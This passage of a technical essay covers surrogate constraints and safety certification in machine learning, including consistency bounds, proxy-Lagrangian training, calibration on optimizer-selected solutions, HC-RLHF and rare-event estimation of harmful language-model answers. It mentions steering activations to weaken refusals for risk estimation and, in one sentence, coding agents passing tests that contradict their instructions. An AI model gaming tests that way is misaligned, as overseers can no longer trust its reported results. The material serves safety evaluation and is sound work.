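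If all the limits are upper limits, and the system can also draw a dummy expert who costs nothing and adds nothing, the surrogate keeps at least 1 − (1 − 1/M)^M of the best possible reward, where M is the number of draws. That is 70% for three draws and never less than 63%. With lower limits, the surrogate can have no solution even when the specification has one. Suppose each of four experts must work on at least 30% of tasks. With three draws per task, drawing all four equally often puts each of them on 58% of tasks. But the surrogate requires every qᵢ to be at least 0.3, which is impossible because the four probabilities add up to 1.

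### A buffer against sampling error

A designer who estimates a constraint from data also needs a margin for sampling error. Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026), in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, work out its price for public programs, such as one in Colombia that paid families to keep children in school. The government wants to pay for as few students as possible while keeping average attendance at or above a target T. A policy p gives each student a probability of receiving the money. C(p) is the average of these probabilities, and Y(p) is the resulting average attendance, including any effect on siblings. The task is to minimize

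C(p) + C₀ · 1[Y(p) < T],

where the last factor is 1 if the policy misses the target and 0 otherwise. C(p) is at most 1, so with C₀ above 1 a policy that misses the target always scores worse than one that meets it.

Because the policy assigns payments at random, Y(p) already changes smoothly with p. Only the indicator for missing the target jumps, from 1 for a miss to 0 otherwise. Dal Torrione and colleagues replace this indicator with an S-shaped curve h that equals 1 up to T, one half at T + ε/2, and 0 from T + ε onwards. The curve is never below the indicator, so the surrogate is conservative. If some policy reaches T + ε, the policy that minimizes the surrogate is certain to meet the true target. In practice, h is flat below T, so gradient descent from a policy that misses the target would only cut payments further. The search should therefore begin with a policy that meets the target.

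A wider buffer requires more payments. If paying for another 1% of students raises average attendance by 0.2 points, a one-point buffer requires paying for another 5%. But a narrower buffer makes h steeper, which magnifies errors in the attendance estimates. With a buffer of width ε and data from N households, the total loss from both effects is roughly ε + 1/(ε√N). This loss is smallest when ε is proportional to N^(−1/4), and it then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

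Dal Torrione and colleagues prove a much better rate, √(log N/N), when some policy can exceed the target by a margin. Suppose the attendance estimates are within B of the truth for all policies at once, and the designer sets C₀ = 2 and ε = 2B. If a policy's true attendance is at least T + 3B, its estimate is at least T + ε, so it incurs no penalty and its total score is at most 1. The policy that training selects must then also score at most 1. Its penalty 2h is therefore at most 1, which means its estimated attendance is at least T + B. Since the estimate is off by at most B, its true attendance is at least T.

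However, the theoretical value of B is too large to use. In an experiment on 10,000 two-child households that paid for each child with probability one half, with attendance measured from 0 to 1 and a failure probability of 1/N, one term of B alone is 18 percentage points. Dal Torrione and colleagues therefore choose the buffer by cross-validation, which fits policies on part of the data and checks them on the rest. In the Colombian data, the resulting policies met the target in most of these checks or missed it only slightly, but the proof does not cover a buffer chosen this way. Dal Torrione and colleagues also develop buffers that are narrower for policies whose effects they can estimate more precisely.

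### How a small loss can hide a large error

When the designer wants the lowest possible error rate instead of a rate under some limit, the question is whether a low surrogate loss implies a low error. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe gave the standard answer in 2006. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let f(x) be the classifier's score for input x, and let u = y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right. Training minimizes the average of a loss such as the hinge, max(0, 1 − u), or the squared loss, (1 − u)². The excess error is the classifier's error rate minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve, and the excess loss is the same difference for the loss. Their theorem has the form

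ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss,

where the function ψ depends only on the choice of loss. For the hinge, ψ(t) = t, so the excess error is at most the excess loss. For the squared loss, ψ(t) = t², so the excess error is only at most the square root of the excess loss. An excess squared loss of 0.01 may therefore hide an excess error of 0.1.

If 55% of annotators would label a request harmful, a filter that flags it has an error rate of 45% against their labels, and one that lets it through has an error rate of 55%. A filter whose score is just on the harmless side of zero lets the request through, so its excess error is 0.10. The expected squared loss is 1 at a score of zero and reaches its minimum of 0.99 at a score of 0.1. The expected hinge loss is also 1 at zero, but it falls to 0.90 at a score of 1.

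As the score moves from zero in the right direction, the expected squared loss at first falls twice as fast as the expected hinge loss. But it curves upwards and stops falling at a score of 0.1, while the expected hinge loss falls in a straight line up to a score of 1. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) proves that the square-root rate is universal for smooth losses of this type, under mild conditions that include some curvature at zero.

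*Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) avoids this with losses that are linear between −1 and 1 and curve only outside that range. One example is 2 − u in the middle, e^(1−u) above 1 and 2 + e^(−1−u) below −1. The pieces join without a kink, and the excess error is at most the excess loss. The table extends the filter example to a request on which annotators are almost evenly split.

| Loss | Excess loss, 55% say harmful | Excess loss, 50.5% say harmful |
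|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Hinge | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Linear-core | 0.105 | 0.01005 |
| Squared | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Logistic | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The straight part of the loss has to be reasonably wide. If it runs only from −τ to τ, the guarantee weakens to a bound of excess loss divided by τ. When Mohri and Zhong shrank τ to 0.00001, the square-root behavior returned. On CIFAR-10 images with corrupted labels, their loss gave 2.6% higher accuracy than cross-entropy.

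The square root matters mainly when annotators are almost evenly split. If at least 90% of annotators agree on every request, each wrong decision has an excess error t of at least 0.8, so t² is at least 0.8t. The excess error is then at most 1.25 times the excess squared loss, so an excess squared loss of 0.01 means an excess error of at most 0.0125. Zhong proves guarantees under a condition of this kind, which statisticians call Massart's noise condition.

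Even the hinge's bound is of little direct use for a safety limit, because it compares the classifier's error rate with that of the best possible classifier, which nobody knows. An excess error of 1 percentage point could mean an error rate of 1% if the best possible rate is 0%, or 21% if it is 20%. A designer who has to stay under a limit needs the hinge's other property, that the average hinge loss is never below the error rate.

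### Bounds for the classifiers that training can produce

The 2006 theorem also compares a classifier with all possible classifiers, while training searches only a restricted set, such as the networks of one architecture. Within a restricted set, even a classifier that minimizes the hinge loss exactly can be very inaccurate.

Suppose a filter has one feature x and one weight w, and labels an input safe when wx is positive. Of all inputs, 90% are safe and have x = 1, while 10% are unsafe and have x = 10. Any positive w labels everything safe, for an error rate of 10%. Any negative w labels everything unsafe, for an error rate of 90%. The average hinge loss is

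0.9 · max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1 · max(0, 1 + 10w),

which has its minimum of 0.99 at w = −0.1. Perfect training on the hinge therefore returns a filter that is wrong 90% of the time, because a positive weight incurs a large loss on the few inputs with x = 10.

In 2022, Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds, where H is the set of classifiers available to training. The bounds measure excess error and excess loss against the best member of H, and have the form

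excess error + M_error ≤ Γ(excess loss + M_loss),

where Γ is an increasing function such as t or √t. Each M is a minimizability gap. It is the lowest average loss that one member of H can achieve, minus the average if we could choose the best member separately for each input. In the filter example, M_loss is 0.99, because separate weights for the two kinds of input would bring the hinge loss to zero, and M_error is 0.10. With Γ(t) = t, the bound allows an excess error of up to 0.89 for the trained filter, and the actual figure is 0.80.

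The bound allows for the failure, but a designer could not have computed the bound beforehand. Zhong describes the minimizability gap as a property that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". The gap is zero if H contains every function, and Zhong identifies other conditions that make it zero or small. The bounds are most informative in those cases. Unlike older results for restricted sets, they also apply to imperfectly trained classifiers. Zhong derives specific versions for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, both with bounded weights. Mohri and Zhong's 2026 results extend to many classes and to structured outputs such as sequences of tags, but assume that H can give any input any score.

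To make classifiers robust to small input changes, adversarial training usually applies a convex loss to the worst permitted change. Zhong proves that for most sets of classifiers in practical use, no informative H-consistency bound exists for such a loss. For example, when an image's two possible labels are equally likely, a network that gives it the same class under every permitted change is wrong half the time. A network whose score is close to zero, positive for some changes and negative for others, can be made wrong whichever label is correct. Yet a convex loss, averaged over the two labels, is lowest at a score of zero, so minimizing it doesn't steer training away from the second network.

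Bounds exist for the ρ-margin loss, but this loss is a ramp that is flat, and so gives no gradient, on inputs the classifier gets clearly wrong. Despite the negative result, certified training keeps its guarantee that a certified loss below log 2 on an image proves the network is robust at that image. A low average loss, however, does not show that the network is close to the most robust one available.

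### Using the true constraint to set the multipliers

A designer who can measure the true constraint does not have to rely on a bound between the constraint and its surrogate. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) develops the theory of the proxy-Lagrangian, a method that uses a smooth surrogate to adjust the model and the exact count to adjust the multipliers.

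The method suits what Cotter and colleagues call rate constraints, which limit a weighted sum of the shares of positive and negative decisions on chosen datasets. A designer can use them to require 95% recall in every country, or near-perfect accuracy on a small set of examples that the classifier must never get wrong. The constraints need careful wording, because if each group's false-positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate.

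With an objective g₀, true constraints g₁ to g_m and smooth surrogates g̃₁ to g̃_m that are never below them, the method uses two functions:

L_θ = λ₀·g₀(θ) + λ₁·g̃₁(θ) + … + λ_m·g̃_m(θ)

L_λ = λ₁·g₁(θ) + … + λ_m·g_m(θ)

The weights λ₀ to λ_m are non-negative and add up to 1. In each round, the algorithm takes a gradient step on θ to lower L_θ. It then measures the true constraints, which requires no gradient, and changes the weights to raise L_λ. This shifts weight to the constraints that the model violates, or back to the objective if the model satisfies every constraint. The algorithm saves models as it runs.

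Ordinary Lagrangian training is a zero-sum game, because one player minimizes the same function that the other maximizes. Here the two players use different functions, so the game is not zero-sum. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, is believed to be intractable in general, so the proof uses a weaker kind of equilibrium.

If we had moved all the objective's weight to constraint i in every round of a run, L_λ would have risen by λ₀·gᵢ(θ) in each round. The rule for updating the weights keeps the average gain from any such swap below a small number ε_λ. If we draw one of the run's models at random, with probability proportional to the λ₀ of its round, its expected violation of constraint i is therefore at most ε_λ divided by the average λ₀. Models from rounds with serious violations are unlikely to be drawn, because λ₀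 was low in those rounds.

The method's expected objective is close to that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. This guarantee is no better than the one for training with the surrogate alone, but the true constraints usually allow more models, so the method may achieve a better objective.

The guarantee requires very long runs. Suppose there is one constraint on a rate, the objective has a range of 1, and some model meets the surrogate limit with 5 percentage points to spare. Even if every round finds the best possible θ, the theorem guarantees an expected violation below one percentage point only after about 24 million rounds.

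### A random mixture of models

The guarantee covers the mixture, not each model in it. Suppose the limit is a 5% violation rate, and the mixture uses a model with a 0% rate half the time and a model with a 10% rate the other half. The mixture complies, but a designer who draws one model and deploys it permanently has a 50% chance of deploying the model with the 10% rate. To keep the guarantee, the system has to draw a new model for each input.

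A mixture of every saved model would be unwieldy, so Cotter and colleagues shrink it. They measure the objective and the true constraints for each saved model, then solve a linear program for the probabilities that give the best average objective while keeping the average constraints within their limits. With m constraints, an optimal solution needs at most m + 1 models with nonzero probability, so a single constraint requires at most two.

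The experiment in *Two-Player Games* used a linear classifier to predict from the Adult census data whether a person earns over $50,000. For each of four groups (Black, White, female and male), the share of high earners that the classifier correctly identified had to be at least 95% of the share it identified overall. The table shows the group with the lowest ratio.

| Training | Test error | Lowest ratio, training data | Lowest ratio, test data |
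|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for model and multipliers | 15.5% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Hinge for model, true count for multipliers | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

Training with the hinge alone exceeded the requirement by a wide margin but reduced accuracy. The proxy-Lagrangian met the requirement exactly on the training data with no loss of accuracy, but fell slightly short of it on new data.

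The longer paper compares the two approaches on seven datasets, and the next table shows five of them. Each cell gives the test error, then the largest violation on the training data and on the test data, in percentage points.

| Task | Hinge for both | True count for multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 14.4%; 0.0; 0.3 | 14.3%; 1.8; 5.6 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 36.8%; 0.0; 2.8 | 31.7%; 0.0; 1.1 |
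| Matching business listings | 25.4%; 0.0; 2.8 | 19.8%; 0.0; 9.0 |
| Recognizing map searches | 31.2%; 1.8; 3.1 | 30.0%; 0.0; 1.8 |
| Filtering search results | 33.7%; 0.0; −0.1 | 32.4%; 0.0; 1.3 |

Using the true count gave a lower test error in all five tasks, but a larger violation on new data in three of them. The method removes smoothing error on the training data but doesn't reduce sampling error, which the hinge happened to partly offset by being stricter than necessary. Some groups were small, such as the 345 high earners in the Black group of the Adult training set, for whom a recognition rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 3 points.

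Cotter and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive about which approach works better in practice. They still advise against using the hinge for both updates, and recommend adding slack to the limits because training will overfit them. The single best saved model often did about as well as the mixture, though without a guarantee.

### When nobody can measure the true constraint

The proxy-Lagrangian needs an accurate value of the true constraint throughout training. If the constraint concerns how many positive decisions a classifier makes, a program can count them almost instantly. For robustness, a verifier would have to produce the true count, which may take many minutes per image. For "never enter an unsafe state", no finite run can provide the true value.

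For "give no harmful answer", counting violations requires human judgment. If a cost model did the counting, the multipliers would enforce a second surrogate, including its errors. But updating the multipliers requires only the count, and less often than training the model requires gradients, so a developer could have people label a sample of answers from time to time. If at most 1% of answers may be harmful and the true rate is 2%, a sample of 1,000 will contain more than ten harmful answers about 99% of the time, and the multiplier will rise as it should.

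The same sample is useless for measuring rare harms, because it will almost always contain none. The measured constraint then looks satisfied, and the algorithm shifts weight from safety back to the objective.

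## How can the gap be tested on the system that training returns?

An optimizer is more likely than a random draw to pick a solution that the surrogate wrongly accepts, so the surrogate's accuracy on random inputs is weak evidence about the returned solution. The designer has to test that solution against the specification itself.

### A margin that covers the wrong points

Conformal prediction is a standard way to turn errors on held-out data into a safety margin. Let g(x) ≤ 0 be the true constraint on a design x, such as a pipe layout, and let g̃ be its surrogate. The designer draws 99 random designs, computes g(x) for each with a slow simulator, and ranks the errors g(x) − g̃(x) from lowest to highest. The margin q is the 90th error. The error of one more random design is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking, so it is at most q with probability 90%. This result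 depends on almost no assumptions about the surrogate. The designer then requires g̃(x) + q ≤ 0.

But it does assume that the next design is random. Thind and colleagues prove that such a margin puts no limit on the selected risk, the probability that the solution an optimizer returns violates the true constraint. In their example, a design consists of two numbers u and v between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v − 1 ≤ 0 and the surrogate is v − 1. The surrogate ignores u, so its error is u, and with plenty of data the 90% margin is 0.9. The tightened constraint is v − 1 + 0.9 ≤ 0, or v ≤ 0.1.

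Suppose the designer wants u and v to be as large as possible. The solver returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, which violates the true constraint by 0.1. Only 5% of the random designs that pass the tightened constraint violate the true one, yet the solver picks one of them every time. If the designer preferred a small u, the solver would return u = 0, which satisfies the true constraint. The selected risk is therefore the share of objectives that favor a large u, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. A 99% margin moves the solution to u = 1 and v = 0.01, which still violates the true constraint, but by less. The surrogate v − ½ leads to the same result even though it errs equally often in both directions, so the problem doesn't depend on the surrogate always being too lenient.

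A common statistical correction for this kind of mismatch, which gives more weight to test points that resemble the ones met in use, doesn't work here. The solver's answers lie exactly on the line v = 0.1, and a random design has zero probability of landing on it, so there are no test points on the line to reweight.

The effect is large in practice. Thind and colleagues fitted surrogates to simulators of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network, and added a 90% margin to each.

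| Task | Violations without margin | Violations with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

On random designs, the same margins gave between 89% and 94% coverage. A separate experiment on the reactor and the plant measured coverage at the returned solutions. Coverage fell below 90% in 26 of 30 runs, and to 17% in the worst. Random designs equally close to the boundary had better coverage in almost every run that allowed the comparison, so the low coverage came mainly from the optimizer's choice of designs rather than from a surrogate that is poor near the boundary. When the researchers added a penalty that pulled the solver towards the interior, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

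### Calibrating on returned solutions

A proposed alternative, Selected-Risk Calibration (SRC), runs the optimizer many times and checks the solutions it returns. The designer draws two batches of objectives like those expected in use, for example with different prices. The designer uses the first batch to size several candidate margins so that they all cost the same, and the second to choose the candidate with the fewest violations. The designer then fixes that margin, solves 300 new objectives, runs the simulator on each returned solution and counts the violations.

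The study aimed for a selected risk of at most 12% and certified a margin if it had at most 19 violations in 300, or 6.3%. The limit is well below 12% because the study tested 40 margins and accepted a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any of them, which leaves 0.125% for each. A margin with a true risk of 12% would have 36 violations on average, and the chance of 19 or fewer is below 0.125%.

Thind and colleagues then tested 30 of the margins on new objectives. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, while the eight rejected margins had rates between 13% and 20%.

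Another experiment omitted the certification step and fitted a more flexible correction to the surrogate's errors at returned solutions. With the same budget, this method had no more violations than the rival method in 57 of 62 comparisons. However, 42% of the reactor designs still violated the constraint with the smallest budget, and between 7% and 10% of designs did on the three tasks with the largest. A designer needs the certificate to know whether their violation rate is high or low.

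The certificate holds only if the designer fixes the margin before drawing the certification objectives, the solver and settings stay the same afterwards, and the simulator gives the true constraint. One certified margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The certified risk is an average over five families of objectives, so a risk of 12% could mean 60% in one family and none in the other four.

The proof is not specific to reactors, but it requires a procedure that the designer can run hundreds of times. The developer of a language model usually has one expensive training run and one resulting model. The random trials must then be prompts instead of objectives, and the developer must draw them after fixing the model.

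### A test that can refuse to return a model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a test of this kind into fine-tuning. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two parts. It trains on one part under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit. K depends on the batch size and on the size of the held-out set, and the researchers inflate it because a model that has trained on certain prompts tends to look safer on them than it is.

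The other part of the prompts is for the test. From the model's n answers to them, the method computes an upper confidence limit on the mean cost,

mean + t · (standard deviation)/√n,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted failure probability δ. If the upper limit is above τ, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. With 4,000 held-out prompts, a standard deviation of 8, δ = 10% and τ = 0, the mean has to be below about −0.16. The pessimism in training only makes a pass more likely. As with certified training, the guarantee comes entirely from the check at the end.

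The method guarantees a probability of at most δ that it returns a model whose mean cost exceeds τ. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of answers, and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

HC-RLHF certifies only the mean score from a cost model, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. With 4,000 test prompts, a model would pass even if 60% of its answers had a cost of 5 and the rest a cost of −10. It is also doubtful that a cost of zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the safe and unsafe labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Lowering every cost by the same amount would fit those comparisons equally well, but could turn a failed test into a pass.

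In 30 trials on a small model with δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose mean cost was over the limit. If the trials were independent, 30 without a failure are just enough to exclude a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence. However, every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would reject a model that was over the limit.

A final test can use the specification itself, even if training used a surrogate. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy on a cost that counts violations, then test the original requirement that at least a share p of episodes contain none. They first treat every possible share as equally likely, then update this belief after each episode. After s safe episodes and no unsafe ones, the probability that the true share is above p is 1 −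 p^(s+1). For p = 95%, 58 safe episodes in a row bring this probability to 95%. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to have people label a sample of its answers and to put a confidence limit on the share they consider harmful, a test that the model with 60% harmful answers would fail almost immediately.

### What sampling, search and verification can establish

An adversarial search can prove that a system breaks its specification by finding a violation. Failing to find one does not prove that the system meets the specification, as the weak attack on the digit classifiers showed. A sound verifier can prove that a region contains no violation, but if it neither proves this nor finds a counterexample, its bounds may just have been too loose.

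Neither method measures how often violations happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about red teaming, in which testers look for prompts that cause harmful behavior. Finding one such prompt doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. Random sampling does measure frequency, but the number of trials limits how low a frequency it can measure.

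If a system fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit after n clean trials,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the resulting sample sizes as 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Three thousand trials without a failure are thus compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses.

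Most public safety benchmarks are too small to rule out rare harmful answers. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Even the largest set reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, can only support an upper limit of 0.14% on the rate of harmful answers when the model gives none.

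The formula also requires independent trials. If 3,000 prompts are 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, a test with no failures supports a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined the near-zero results that AI developers publish. One came from repeated attempts at a single task. In another, the denominator was the number of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, so it wasn't a number of independent trials either. A reported 0% can't be interpreted without the number of trials, since it might be four failures in 1,000, rounded down.

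Testers may also not know which kinds of failure to count. They can still estimate the probability that the next trial will reveal a new kind. A classical method is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 3,000 trials, the estimate is 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives an upper limit on this probability that stays valid whenever testers decide to stop, whereas most limits become invalid if testers keep going until the result looks good.

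### Harms too rare to sample

Yang and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion answers to estimate the rate of a one-in-a-billion harm to within 10%. Wu and Hilton (2024) made estimating such probabilities a research problem of its own in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and several faster methods appeared in 2026.

Most of them use importance sampling. The tester builds an unsafe version q of the model p, samples answers y from q, and averages p(y)/q(y) over the samples, counting harmless answers as zero. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 0.00001 under p and 0.1 under q, and q makes them all more likely by the same factor. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is then 0.0001 for each harmful answer. About 100 of 1,000 samples from q will be harmful, so the average will be about 0.00001, which is the correct probability. With 1,000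 samples from p, the tester would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that weakens refusals. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the rates from those 10,000 samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

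The method's weakness is that the unsafe version may fail in different ways from the real model. Suppose a tenth of the real model's harmful answers comply from the first word, while the rest begin with a refusal and drift into compliance. If the unsafe version almost always complies at once, a typical estimate will be a tenth of the true value. The estimates are still correct on average, but only because an occasional run includes a drifting answer with a very large weight.

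Yang and colleagues train the unsafe version instead, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. Training needs a differentiable surrogate for the harmful event, but the final estimate counts the event itself, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate less accurate without biasing it. They tested the method mainly on the appearance of particular words, because they could calculate those probabilities precisely by other means. For GPT-2 and events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 128 samples after training were typically enough to get within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95% of attempts. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, even including training. For fairly common events, ordinary sampling used less. Nobody has yet confirmed this accuracy for realistic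 failures, such as an agent deleting a database, because their true probabilities are unknown.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces harmful answers without using an unsafe version of it. The method starts many answers with the original model, pauses at intervals, copies the partial answers that look likely to become harmful and drops some of the others. It weights the answers so that this copying and dropping doesn't bias the estimate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look dangerous, and the method continues 500 copies of those and 500 of the rest. The dangerous group keeps its total weight of 1%, so each copy in it has a weight of 0.002%. If 50 of those copies end in harm and none of the other answers do, the estimate is 0.1%.

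The estimate is correct on average no matter how badly the method recognizes danger, but poor recognition makes it noisier. On a story-writing task where toxic endings had a probability of about 0.0012%, the best version's average estimate over 40 runs was within 1% of the reference value, but the estimates varied between runs by more than that value. The samples also remain usable if the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, their main method was off by 1% to 2%, while two methods that had learned to produce the original kind of harm were off by about 60%.

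In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the difference between a model before and after safety training to raise its failure rate until failures are common enough to measure, and then extrapolate back. With about 1,000 labeled answers and an unlabeled scan that takes little compute, they estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B.

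The methods from Angell, Yang and Liu's groups estimate the risk for one given prompt, and a learned judge usually decides which answers are harmful. If the judge misses a type of harm, the estimate excludes it, no matter how many samples the tester takes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high wastes the auditors' time.

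### When the inputs change

All these limits apply only to inputs from the distribution that the testers sampled. Thind and colleagues prove that if the distribution changes, the risk rises by at most the total variation distance between the old distribution and the new one, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For rare harms, even a small change can make a certificate nearly useless. If the distance is 1 percentage point, a certified limit of 12% rises to 13%, but a limit of 0.1% rises to 1.1%, which is 11 times as high.

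A language model's chance of giving a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

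Testers can also forecast the worst case among future queries. If a share F of queries has a risk below some threshold, then n new queries include at least one above it with probability 1 − Fⁿ. Suppose one query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%. A test with 100 queries has about a 10% chance of including such a query, while 10,000 queries from users will almost certainly include one. Such forecasts were accurate on held-out rewordings, but the data was split at random, so rewordings of the same request appeared both in the data used to make the forecasts and in the data used to check them. Forecasting new topics is harder. The formula also doesn't account for users who deliberately search for high-risk wordings.

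### When a test becomes a surrogate

A test that developers use to choose between models is part of the optimization. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-prompt test that allows no failures. If developers test 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes and can be released. Its pass is then mostly a result of the search, for the same reason that the best of many noisy scores is too high.

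The correction is to divide the permitted error among the candidates, as SRC does with its 40 margins. For 20 models, each test must run at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, which takes twice as many prompts for the same limit. This still works when developers build the models one after another if they learn only that each model failed, because the test prompts then cannot influence what they build next. If they see which prompts a model failed on and train on them, the correction no longer applies, and they need new prompts. Likewise, HC-RLHF's stated guarantee no longer holds if a developer gets "No Solution Found", adjusts the settings and tests again on the same held-out prompts.

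Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to minimize the estimated probability of a bad output, which would generalize adversarial training. This may produce safer models, but the estimate then becomes a surrogate, and the optimizer can lower it by shifting harm to cases the estimator misses. The final model therefore has to be tested with a different estimator or fresh samples. Coding agents that passed tests contradicting their instructions are an extreme case of the same problem.

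### A sequence of checks

A designer can separately check each place where meaning gets lost. Suppose a chatbot is allowed to give at most one harmful answer in 1,000.

To check whether a definition of "harmful" matches what was intended, people who did not write it should read answers it accepts and answers it rejects, and mark those they disagree with. A random sample shows how common disagreements are. If reviewers object to none of 300 randomly chosen accepted answers, they would object to fewer than 1% of all accepted answers, with 95% confidence. Deliberately chosen unusual answers are better for finding what the definition left out. For an image classifier, trying a digit shifted by one pixel would have exposed a gap in the norm-ball specification before anyone trained on it.

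**From specification to surrogate.** The designer should compare the cost model's scores with careful human labels on the final model's answers. This matters most for answers just inside the cost limit and those with the best helpfulness scores, where optimization is most likely to have exploited an error. If an exact count or a sound verifier exists, the test should use it instead of the surrogate. Any adversarial search should use a different loss from the one used in training. If the comparison leads to more training, the compared answers become training data, and the next model must be tested on new ones.

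**From surrogate to finite data.** The last check needs fresh prompts, a fixed model and a rule that the designer writes down in advance, including what happens if the model fails. To test for a limit of one harmful answer in 1,000, the designer needs 2,995 independent answers that human reviewers all find harmless. A model that produces harmful answers at half the permitted rate would pass only 22% of the time, so a larger test may be worth planning, such as 7,800 answers with up to three failures allowed. After release, the designer should repeat the test on a random sample of real conversations, because the first result applies only to prompts like those in the test.
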